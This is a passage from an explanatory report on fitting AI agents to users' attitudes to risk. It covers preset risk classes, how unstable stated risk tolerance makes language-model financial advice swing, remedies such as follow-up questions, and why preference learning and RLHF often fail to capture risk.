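Clatterbuck and colleagues propose matching users to agents with preset risk profiles, so that the model doesn't have to interpret the user's words. The developer asks each user the general 0-to-10 question from the German survey and sorts the answers into five classes, each with its own agent. Their example is an agent that decides when to arrive for an international flight.

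| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Experts label the possible actions in each area of life from extremely safe to extremely risky, or the developer ranks them by a formula. The most cautious profile might judge every action by the worst 5% of its possible outcomes.

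The agent then adjusts to the user separately in each area. After a few bookings, it might ask whether the layovers were too long, too short or just right. If the user keeps choosing tight connections, the agent plans riskier trips but doesn't change how it handles their investments. If the user's behaviour differs greatly from their answer, the agent can move them to another class.

Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that this scheme "may outperform" methods that rely on learning alone. They argue that the most trustworthy evidence about risk attitudes is coarse, and that a finely tuned model would fit the noise in a user's answers. Answering one question also takes much less effort than working through a long series of lotteries, and keeping the learning within one area stops a wrong inference from spreading to others. But they ran no experiment, and they call for more research. No published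 test seems to compare the scheme with learning alone.

It seems hard to justify putting a user in an extreme class based on one answer. Correcting for measurement error as before, with an average of 4.4 and a reliability of 0.61, changes an answer of 10 to 7.8 and an answer of 0 to 1.7. Both fall outside the extreme classes when rounded to the nearest whole number. A developer could reserve those classes for users whose behaviour confirms their answer.

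The arrival times also depend on more than attitude to risk. Someone who enjoys airports may arrive early without being cautious, and missing a flight is worse when the next one leaves the following day. A travel agent might do better to ask about travel than about risk in general, as the German survey suggests.

### Copying the user or limiting the choice

Preset classes also give the developer control over how much risk any user can choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a *proxy agent*, which copies its user's attitude, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Many designs fall in between. An agent might copy any attitude except those the developer considers unreasonable, or start from a default and move only partway towards the user's attitude.

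A short menu of pension funds is a familiar off-the-shelf tool. Charles Schwab's conservative model portfolio holds 30% in shares and its aggressive one 80%. From 1970 to 2014 they would have returned 8.1% and 10.0% a year, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. Customers can compare these figures and choose, but no portfolio on the menu is entirely in shares.

The case for a proxy is strongest when an agent represents its user to other people. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents them if it is much bolder than they are. A more general argument is that people may care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who dislikes having their savings put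 at risk would object to the bet even though it made them richer.

Some users' attitudes to risk are unreasonable. A self-driving car should not exceed the speed limit by 30 miles per hour just because its owner would. Human professionals don't simply copy their clients either. A doctor need not order every possible test for a very anxious patient, and a financial adviser need not help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency, even though the adviser cannot stop them. Developers also share responsibility for what their agents do, so a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation. For these reasons, and because individual attitudes are hard to measure, Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the off-the-shelf tool.

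The speeding car endangers other people, so it doesn't show that a developer may overrule someone who is risking only their own money. A developer who wants to avoid lawsuits will also tend to set the limits too cautiously, because users are more likely to sue over a large loss than over a gain they never made. Firm limits are easier to justify where other people would bear the harm. For a user's own savings, a cautious default that the user can override after seeing the possible losses would protect most people without deciding for them.

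## How errors in a user's stated risk tolerance pass into advice

If an agent sets its risk level from what a user reports, any error in the report carries over into its advice. The problem is worst when the agent relies heavily on one answer, as GPT-4o did when Ross and Lo had it build portfolios. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving models two answers that the same real person had given at different times. This test doesn't require knowing the right portfolio, because the advice should stay roughly the same if the person's attitude and circumstances haven't changed.

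### Two answers from one person

The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed a group of households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, respondents chose one of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take, from substantial to none. In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these respondents, 41% chose a different answer in 2009, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

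The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people probably changed their minds. But the average answer hardly moved (from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4), so the crisis did not shift everyone's answers in the same direction. Answers also changed without a crisis. In the Basel and Berlin study by Frey and colleagues, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more.

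Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the survey, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. In each prompt, they gave a household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and one risk answer, and asked what percentage of the financial assets should be in stocks. Each household had two prompts, which differed only in the risk answer because all the other facts stayed at their 2007 values. The researchers also repeated each prompt for the first 200 households to measure how much the advice varied by chance. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

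| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The recommended share in stocks moved by 20 percentage points or more for 23% to 35% of households, depending on the model. For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, 20 points means moving $7,400 into or out of stocks. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when it told the model to act in the client's best interest. The six-month ratings from Basel and Berlin moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the crisis doesn't explain the result.

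### Human advisers rely less on the answer

Any adviser who ties a portfolio tightly to one answer will pass on the error in it. Human advisers seem to tie it less tightly. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public how much five invented clients should put into risky assets for retirement. Each extra point of declared risk tolerance, on a scale up to 5, raised the professionals' recommendation by 5.3 percentage points and the lay advisers' by 3.8. (The paper's text gives 6.2 and 4.2, but those are coefficients that ignore the limits of 0% and 100%.)

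By these figures, a professional would recommend about 21 points more for a client who declared a 5 than for an otherwise identical client who declared a 1. Bakshi and colleagues ran a similar test on the seven models, pairing each of 100 household profiles with every answer from 0 to 10. The advice at 10 was 48 to 72 points above the advice at 0. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ, but it fits a later study by Rumpf's team. According to Bakshi and colleagues, that study found a language model about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advisers. *AI Financial Advice*, by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), describes another comparison in which models were far more sensitive than people, though the models' answers also varied a good deal at random.

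The professionals in the German experiment gave more weight to age, recommending 29 points less for clients over 65 than for those under 35. Advisers with riskier portfolios of their own also recommended more risk to clients. Rumpf and colleagues cite Canadian data in which the adviser's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation in advice as all the client's characteristics together. A client who gives the same answer to two human advisers may therefore get quite different portfolios.

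A recent study of 190 professional advisers and nine AI services, described in Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*, seems to conflict with this finding. Most of the AI services responded less than the advisers did to differences in clients' circumstances. Both findings could be true if models respond strongly to stated risk tolerance and weakly to everything else, which is the pattern Ross and Lo found.

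### How far the advice should move

Some change in the advice is justified when a client's answer changes, because the answer carries information about the client. If each answer is the person's true attitude plus random error, a retest correlation of 0.47 means that 47% of the variation in answers comes from real differences in attitude and 53% from error.

The correction for noise given earlier started from the population average and moved part of the way towards the user's answer. An adviser who knows the client's age, education, income and wealth can start from a better guess, namely the answer that those facts predict:

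best estimate = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction).

In the survey, the facts predict 21% of the variation in answers. Taking that part away leaves 79%, made up of 53% error and 26% real differences in attitude that the facts do not predict. The weight on the answer is the real share of what is left:

λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

This is lower than 0.47 because the facts already provide some of the reliable information. If the facts predict an answer of 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. A model that changes its recommended stock share by 27 points for each full level of attitude should therefore change it by about 9 points when the answer changes by one level.

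A model that treats every answer as fully reliable will move its advice about three times as far as it should by this standard, since 1/0.33 is about 3. To test whether models already discount the answer, Bakshi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating that answers to the question are very reliable. A model that normally discounts the answer should respond more strongly with this sentence included. For five of the seven models, the response without the sentence was already 96% to 100% as strong as with it. It was 89% as strong for Haiku and 77% for Sonnet, but under the theory it should be 33%. By this estimate, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the answers justified.

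That multiple rests on five assumptions:

1. Each answer is the true attitude plus an error unrelated to that attitude.
2. The error is also unrelated to the client's age, wealth and other facts.
3. The model's advice changes in proportion to the answer and the facts.
4. The retest correlation measures reliability, which means that no one's attitude really changed between interviews.
5. A model's response when told that the answer is very reliable shows how much it thinks attitude should matter.

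The first assumption is doubtful at the ends of the scale, because someone who wants no risk can only err by overstating their tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues also ran the calculation treating the four answers as ranges on a continuous scale of risk tolerance, which gave a weight of 0.40 and a multiple of 2.0 to 2.7. No one can check the fifth assumption directly. If a model ignored the added sentence and kept discounting the user's answer internally, the multiple is too high. If it treated the sentence as a request to give the answer more weight, the multiple is too low.

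The fourth assumption matters most. If some people's risk tolerance really changed between 2007 and 2009, 0.47 understates how reliable the answers are, and more of the change in the advice is justified.

| Assumed reliability | Weight on the answer | Actual movement as a multiple of justified movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
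| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The six-month retest supports a reliability of 0.57, and the average for self-ratings of risk-taking in the same study is 0.68. Based on these figures, most of the models seem to shift their advice about twice as far as they should. Sonnet's shift would be about right if the reliability were 0.80, but that is higher than any single-question retest result the researchers know of.

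### Younger clients get the least stable advice

Averaged over the seven models, the advice moved by 20.4 points for households under 40 and by 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answer more often (53% against 34%), and each one-point change on the 0-to-10 scale moved their advice by 8.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the older group. The effect was smaller for older clients because the models limit how much they recommend putting into stocks at that age, whatever the client's answer.

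The poorest third of households also received less stable advice than the richest third (17.1 points against 11.2). Much of this gap comes from age, since the median age was 40 in the poorest third and 55 in the richest. Bakshi and colleagues found no reliable link between wealth and the stability of advice after holding age, income and education constant. They could not test the poorest households because the sample left out anyone with less than $5,000.

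The researchers observed recommendations but not returns, so whether the instability harms anyone is unknown. The effects of a poor allocation have the most time to compound for young investors, though they also have longer to correct it.

### Three ways to steady the advice

The simplest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues' warning said that the user's answer about risk tolerance is not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different one a couple of years later. It reduced how far the advice moved with the answer by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the warning, Sonnet, Haiku, Grok and Mistral responded to the answer at 37% to 46% of their usual strength, which is close to the theoretical ideal.

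The warning also led the models to pull everyone towards a generic middle portfolio and give more weight to age, which the theory does not support. The average recommended stock share rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. In theory, the correction should move each client's answer towards what that client's own facts predict, which would raise the average recommended stock share by only about 2 percentage points.

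Another remedy is to ask more questions. The researchers added each person's answers to three questions from the Basel and Berlin study about how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Errors in stated risk tolerance then changed the advice less for most models, but the advice also differed less between people. The added stability is not worth that loss, since recommending 50% stocks to everybody would be perfectly stable but useless. Relative to the differences between people, the advice was not measurably steadier for six of the seven models. The extra answers also lowered the average recommended stock share by 6 to 12 percentage points.

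Better questions might do more. Those three concerned particular products and did not measure one attitude three times. By a standard formula, the average of three equally good questions about the same attitude would have a reliability of

3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73,

and the justified weight on that average would rise from 0.33 to about 0.60. Nobody has tested whether the models' advice would become steadier to match.

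The third remedy is to ask the client about the discrepancy. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 200 households, each with its 2007 answer shown as the previous answer and a new answer one level away. The adviser asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version the client replied that they had misunderstood and the old answer still held, and in the other they confirmed that they had changed their mind. The table shows the average change in the advice, compared with the advice given to a client whose answer had stayed the same.

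| | After a mistaken answer | After a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Model reads the warning first | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Model asks the question first | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning dampens both kinds of change equally because it gives the model no way to distinguish them. The question removes nearly all the unwanted movement and slightly strengthens the response to a real change. Sonnet, which had discounted unexplained answers the most, responded 42% more strongly once the client confirmed the change. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit comes from the information in the reply.

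The researchers wrote the replies and made them unambiguous, so the test shows that models will follow a clear correction, but not that real clients can supply one. Someone whose answer shifted with their mood may sincerely describe the change as deliberate. A new client has no previous answer to compare, and a client who makes the same mistake twice gives the adviser no discrepancy to ask about. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) provides some encouraging evidence from real conversations with 64 participants, in which language models often drew out clients' preferences as well as human advisers did.

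### How often to ask again

An adviser with long-term clients must also decide when to ask them about their risk tolerance again. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models this choice for an automated investment manager. In the model, the client's true risk aversion occasionally changes for personal reasons, such as a new income, and the adviser only learns of this by asking. But recent market returns also affect the answer, so clients overstate their risk tolerance after a good run and understate it after a fall. Asking often keeps the adviser's information current, while waiting longer lets the effects of good and bad months cancel out.

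If the adviser asks every φ months, the average relative error in its estimate of the client's risk tolerance is roughly

√(2/π) × [(1 − q) × b/√φ + q × √(b²/φ + s²)], with q = p(φ − 1)/2.

Here b is how strongly one month of market returns distorts a reply, s is the typical size of a personal change, p is the chance of such a change in any month, and q is the average chance that the client has changed since the adviser last asked. With values that Capponi and colleagues use for illustration (p = 0.05, s = 0.64 and b ≈ 0.23), the error is about 18% if the adviser asks every month, 12% if every four months, and 18% if once a year. The best interval is longer for clients who react strongly to the market and shorter for those whose lives change often.

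Some firms already discourage frequent changes to a client's risk score. Wealthfront, an automated investment manager, allowed one change a month and encouraged clients who attempted more than three in a year to go elsewhere. *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2021) describes a related model in which the client sets the schedule for updating preferences when opening the account, and the adviser works from older preferences between updates.

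The case for waiting holds only if the adviser discards the old answer each time it gets a new one. If it instead averages a returning client's answers, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest, an extra answer should usually help. But an average is slow to reflect a real change in risk tolerance, so averaging works best if the adviser also asks about any large discrepancy.

### Correcting an answer or overriding a wish

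When a client declines all risk and a model raises their stock allocation from 4% to 22%, the model may be correcting a mistaken answer or overriding a real preference. A single answer isn't enough to tell which. Such corrections may make estimates of risk tolerance more accurate on average but still be wrong for clients who really are that cautious.

Researchers disagree about how closely advice should follow the stated answer. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. Ross and Lo report that those models relied on stated risk tolerance, as their own did. They consider this a fault because it neglects a client's capacity for risk, as distinct from willingness to take it. Age, income and savings are good evidence of how large a loss a client could afford,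 so an adviser can reasonably use them to limit the risk. They are much weaker evidence of how much risk the client wants, which is for the client to say.

Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues found that human advisers give worse advice because they cater to clients' requests, much as doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients who insist on them.

Capponi and colleagues model a case in which following a client's wishes lowers their returns. Investors tend to become more cautious in recessions, but in the historical data the model uses, that is when stocks offer a better return for their risk. In the simulations, a client who cut stocks from 60% to 42% in every recession earned an average of 74% over ten years, while one who stayed at 60% earned 88%. In the worst 1% of cases, both lost about 12% or more. The model treats the extra caution as part of the client's true risk aversion, so an adviser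 who ignored it would be overruling a real preference rather than correcting an error. Capponi and colleagues suggest showing clients these figures and encouraging them to keep the portfolio fixed, which leaves the decision with the client.

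## Learning a user's risk function from comparisons

People who cannot describe their attitude to risk may still know which of two options they would rather have. Preference modelling uses such choices to learn what the user prefers. The developer shows the user two options, records the choice, fits a scoring function to all the choices so far and picks the next pair. Once the scores predict the user's choices well enough, the agent uses them to act on the user's behalf.

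The scoring function V contains one or more unknown numbers, such as the coefficient α in CARA utility. The logistic choice rule gives the probability of each answer, with V replacing expected utility and β again setting how closely choices follow the scores.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the usual assumption behind this rule, which is that a random error shifts the utility of each option and the person picks the option with the higher result. The error is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

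Multiplying the probabilities of all the user's answers gives the likelihood of a candidate value of α:

L(α) = P(answer 1 | α) × P(answer 2 | α) × … × P(answer n | α).

The simplest way to fit the function is to choose the α with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian fit instead keeps a probability for every candidate and updates all of them after each answer:

new probability of α = old probability of α × P(answer | α) / T,

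where T is the sum of the top line over all the candidates, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This takes more computing, but it also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which matters when a user has answered only two or three questions.

### Two answers about a coin flip

Suppose a user has CARA utility and the developer asks about a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The user prefers a sure $40. The flip is worth exactly $40 to someone whose α solves

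1 − e^(−40α) = ½(1 − e^(−100α)),

which gives α ≈ 0.0082. More cautious people take the $40, so the user's coefficient must be higher than that. The developer then offers a sure $30, and the user prefers the flip. The same calculation with 30 in place of 40 puts α below about 0.018. A third question, about a sure $35, would divide the remaining range at about 0.0128.

This reasoning fails if the user makes a single mistake. Suppose the user's true coefficient α is 0.01, so the flip is worth $38 to them, but they misread the second question and take the $30. The noise-free fit now puts α above 0.018, which rules out the true value, and the agent will accept $30 instead of the flip. If the developer repeats the question and the user answers correctly, no coefficient fits all the answers.

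The logistic rule allows for mistakes. In the next table, V is the certainty equivalent in dollars and β is 0.2, so the user picks an option worth $5 more to them 73% of the time. Comparing certainty equivalents instead of utilities also avoids the fault that Apesteguia and Ballester found, because a more cautious person is then always less likely to choose the flip over a sure amount. Each of the five candidate coefficients starts with a probability of 20%. The last column adds two correct answers given after the mistake, with the user taking the flip over a sure $25 and over a sure $35.

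| α | Value of the flip | Both answers correct | Second answer mistaken | Two more correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | $47 | 14% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.005 | $44 | 21% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 (true) | $38 | 35% | 6% | 38% |
| 0.02 | $28 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.04 | $17 | 5% | 58% | 2% |

The mistake still does a lot of damage, but the true value keeps some probability and recovers as correct answers come in.

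β determines how much each answer counts. With β = 1, the two correct answers would have raised the probability of the true value to 83%, but the mistaken one would have cut it to about 0.02%. With β = 0.02, two correct answers would have left it at its starting 20%. A developer can estimate β from how often a user contradicts themselves, though this takes more answers than most users will give. People's lottery choices change so much on retest that a realistic β is probably low. Under the logistic rule, a mistake on an easy question is almost impossible, but someone who misreads the screen can get any question wrong. Adding a small fixed chance of a random answer would account for such mistakes.

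To choose, the agent can average the values of the flip, weighted by the probabilities. After the two correct answers, this average is about $37. The agent would therefore take a sure $40 over the flip, take the flip over a sure $35, and have good reason to check with the user when the two options were close.

### Choosing the next question

A question is useful when the remaining candidate risk functions predict different answers to it. Nearly everyone would take the flip over a sure $10, so asking about it teaches the developer very little. The developer can use information theory to calculate how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average, measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely candidates. After the two correct answers in the example, a question about a sure $10 would yield an average of 0.03 bits, and one about a sure $35 would yield 0.27.

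Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that an algorithm that picks informative comparisons can help estimate a user's attitude to risk from lottery choices, although they advise against relying on hypothetical choices. They also point out that people find it harder to choose between options that are closer in quality, so the questions that narrow the range fastest are often the most tiring. An agent could avoid a separate quiz by varying the risk among its ordinary suggestions. For example, a travel assistant that shows three flights could include a tight connection and a long layover in its early lists, though the user would then see some flights they don't want.

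Asking only about the $100 flip would also leave the shape of the user's utility curve unknown. That flip is worth $38 under both CARA with α = 0.01 and CRRA with γ = 0.28, but a $1,000 flip is worth $69 under CARA and $380 under CRRA. A single choice between a sure $200 and the $1,000 flip would therefore separate the two curves, while more questions about the $100 flip would not. An algorithm that assumes CARA from the start would never ask the $1,000 question to test for CRRA.

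### Why ordinary reward models miss risk

Developers already train language models on comparisons through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes RLHF as a loop in which the developer collects comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fits a reward function to them with the logistic rule, trains the system on that reward, and repeats. This process might seem to capture a user's risk attitude automatically.

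Comparisons usually don't reveal a user's risk function, because raters compare finished results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simple example. A safe action always earns a reward of 0, while a risky one has equal chances of a win and of losing 10. A rater who never makes mistakes prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, whatever the win is worth. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has the higher average reward and the agent should take it. If it is worth 9, the agent should choose the safe action. Both values fit every comparison the rater could make, so collecting more comparisons cannot show which is correct.

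The training step adds a problem of its own. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write the aim of RLHF as choosing the model π that maximises

the sum, over all prompts x and responses y, of π(y | x) × r(x, y),

where r is the learned reward. This is an average, and a system that maximises it pays no attention to how widely the rewards spread. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, observe that most methods of learning from preferences have the same aim.

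In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) tested a well-known agent of this kind, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. They designed experiments in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares) to check whether the agent is *risk-aligned*, meaning that it acts in accordance with its user's risk preference. They conclude that the comparisons the agent collects may contain no information about risk because of how it asks its questions, and that its learning algorithm does not explicitly represent risk. Their one-page abstract gives no figures, and no fuller paper seems to have followed, so the size of the resulting errors is unknown.

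A developer can make an agent more cautious by changing its training objective, but this leaves open how cautious a particular user wants it to be. One option is to train the agent on conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace the usual limit on average harm with a condition on the whole distribution of harm, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that objectives such as conditional value at risk make a robot's planner sensitive to risk without modelling the risk sensitivity of the person who supplies the preferences.

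### When a learned score can carry the attitude

Expected utility is an average, so an agent that maximises its average score can still match the user's caution. If the learned scores for $0, $40 and $100 have the same spacing as the user's utilities, the agent will be exactly as cautious as the user. The comparisons therefore have to determine the spacing of the scores as well as their order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out mathematically which kinds of comparison do this, given unlimited data.

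| What the user compares | What the answers determine | Can the score carry the user's risk attitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished results, with no mistakes | Little more than the order of the results | No |
| Finished results, with mistakes that follow the logistic rule | The order and the spacing | Only if the mistakes really depend on utility |
| Gambles, before anyone knows the result | The spacing, apart from the choice of unit and zero | Yes, if the user maximises expected utility |

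People's mistakes make comparisons of finished results more informative. If a person picks the better result 60% of the time in one pair and 90% in another, the logistic rule implies a larger difference in utility in the second pair. The paper warns that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Comparisons between sums of money can't reveal a person's risk preferences this way, because everyone picks $100 over $40 and $40 over nothing practically every time, however cautious they are.

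Whitfill and Slocum make a similar objection to using the rule for language models. Nearly all raters will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly all will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The rule therefore treats these two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe how often raters would choose each answer.

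Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The amounts help a developer decide which faults to fix first, but they don't measure attitudes to risk, because Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. Even a cautious user would pay $40 to receive $40 and $100 to receive $100, so the scores would rise in a straight line with the money received, and an agent that maximised the average score would be risk neutral about money.

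Comparing gambles before the result is known works much better, and ordinary reward-model training sometimes collects such data by accident. For example, a chatbot's recommendation to take a 40-minute connection is a gamble on catching the next flight, so a rater who prefers an answer recommending a three-hour layover gives evidence about their own caution. This evidence is lost if the rater first learns that the traveller caught the flight, because a lucky risk then looks better than a sensible precaution. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that people can judge either the decision or its result, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. A developer who wants to learn about risk should therefore show raters the odds, hide the result and ask which decision was better.

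### A fixed theory or a flexible model

All the calculations so far assume that the user maximises expected utility, but users may not. Most people make both of the Allais choices, and no utility curve fits both, so a learner that assumes expected utility has to treat one of them as a mistake.

*Rank-dependent* theories, which include Buchak's, can fit the pair. They start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Let v be the utility of $5 million divided by the utility of $1 million, with the utility of nothing set to zero. If the function squares the chance, preferring a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million requires

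1 > 0.99² + 0.10²(v − 1), so v is below 2.99,

and preferring a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million requires

0.10²v > 0.11², so v is above 1.21.

Any v between 1.21 and 2.99 is consistent with both choices. A square-root utility curve, for example, gives v = 2.24.

Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities. Tung and colleagues use the version in which a probability p counts as

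w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ).

With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance is weighted as if it were about 8%. This could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, a pattern that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite as a difficulty for expected utility theory.

| Approach | Numbers to fit for each user | Can it fit the Allais choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with CARA or CRRA | 1 | No |
| Rank-dependent utility | About 2 | Yes |
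| Prospect theory | About 5, plus a reference point that separates gains from losses | Yes |
| Flexible learned model | From dozens to billions | Yes, with enough data |

Using the wrong theory of choice under risk can distort what an agent learns about a user's values. Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible action 50 times to find the spread of outcomes, then generated comparisons from artificial users who followed either expected utility theory or prospect theory. They used two learners, one for each theory, to infer what the users valued. Each learner made better decisions when its theory matched the user's. For users who followed prospect theory, the expected-utility learner still did worse than the prospect-theory learner even with more data.

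The weighting formula shows why more data may not help. If a user treats a 1% chance of a collision as 8%, an expected-utility learner can explain their caution only by treating collisions as about eight times as bad as the user thinks they are. But the same user treats a 50% chance as about 45%, so when a collision is that likely, the agent would give it about nine times as much weight as the user does. The experiment is preliminary, and its design favours the matching learner, since real users do not follow any theory exactly.

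Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any of these theories can serve as the standard for an individual user. Some experiments support prospect theory, others favour rank-dependent theories, and others cast doubt on those. Different people's choices in the same task can fit different theories. One person's choices can also vary with the situation. For example, someone might take chances with airport arrival times but not with retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore expect machine learning without a fixed theory to do better. However, they tested neither approach, and they also warn that detailed models overfit noisy answers, which is a strong argument for using a fixed theory.

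When a user has given few answers, a fixed theory helps by ruling out absurd choices. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, for example, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) simulated users who divided a budget between two assets, each of which paid out in one of two equally likely situations. Each user had two parameters, one for CRRA risk aversion and one for *disappointment aversion*, which gives the worse outcome extra weight. Language models read between 1 and 125 of a user's past choices and then recommended how to divide 25 new budgets.

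After only one example, GPT-5 sometimes recommended putting nearly all the money into the more expensive asset. Since the two situations were equally likely, nobody who prefers more money to less would want this, and even the simplest theory would have excluded it. After five examples, GPT-5's recommendations for a typical user were on average within 5% of the best choice, and increasing the number to 125 brought no further improvement for that user. Claude learned both risk aversion and disappointment aversion. GPT-5 learned risk aversion fairly well, at least when the user's aversion was strong, but for most users extra examples did little to correct the disappointment aversion implied by its recommendations.

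The researchers also tried three standard flexible methods that use no theory of risk. All three improved steadily with more data. For the best of them, support vector regression, going from 5 examples to 125 reduced the users' loss of utility by more than 95% for most combinations of the two parameters. These results may overstate how well flexible methods would work in practice, because the simulated users never made a mistake, so there was no noise to overfit. Real users contradict themselves and would rarely answer 125 questions.

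A theory with one or two parameters is probably the best starting point for a new user. The developer can set aside some of the user's answers and adopt a more flexible model only if it predicts them better. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend testing a learned model on new decisions and comparing it with simple methods. If the model's estimates are unstable, they advise asking the user more questions or defaulting to cautious recommendations.

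### Borrowing answers from other users

Other people's answers can make up for the shortage of data about one user by supplying the starting probabilities for the Bayesian calculation. Suppose 40% of earlier users had an α of 0.01, with 20% at each neighbouring value in the table and 10% at each extreme. After the mistaken answer, the true value would have a probability of 17% instead of 6%. But unusual users have to answer more questions before the estimate moves away from the average.

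Pooling everyone's answers into a single reward function is much cruder. Kate values the $100 flip at $38, and Nate, if he is risk neutral, values it at $50. Fitting one value to many answers from both would give about $44. An agent using that value would refuse a sure $42 that Kate would take and accept a sure $47 that Nate would turn down. The fit would also count their disagreement as noise, so it would underestimate how consistent each of them is.

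Ordinary RLHF pools answers in this way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each rater as having their own hidden reward function, but most of the methods it surveys take only pairwise preferences as input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the result of pooling can behave like a "hidden social welfare function", a rule nobody deliberately chose for trading one person's wishes against another's. It adds that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model.

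Recent work on personalised reward models looks for a middle way. A developer can fine-tune a separate model for each user, but Reusens and colleagues note that this is costly and hard to scale. They describe a cheaper method called LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. It learns a few base reward functions that all users share, then gives each user their own set of weights:

reward for this user = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

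The same idea could work for risk. The base functions could be a straight line and a CARA curve with α = 0.04, both scaled to run from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100. The flip is worth $50 under the line and $17 under the curve. A weight of 71% on the line and 29% on the curve gives Kate's $38. The developer would need to learn only one number about her, the weight, and could learn the base functions from thousands of other people's choices between gambles.

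The base functions limit which users the system can represent. No mixture of these two curves will fit someone who enjoys risk and values the flip at $60. Reusens and colleagues leave open whether shared agents can serve people with different preferences without disadvantaging minorities. For risk, a developer could at least include both very cautious and very bold people among those whose choices shape the base functions.

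## Training a language model to follow a chosen risk function

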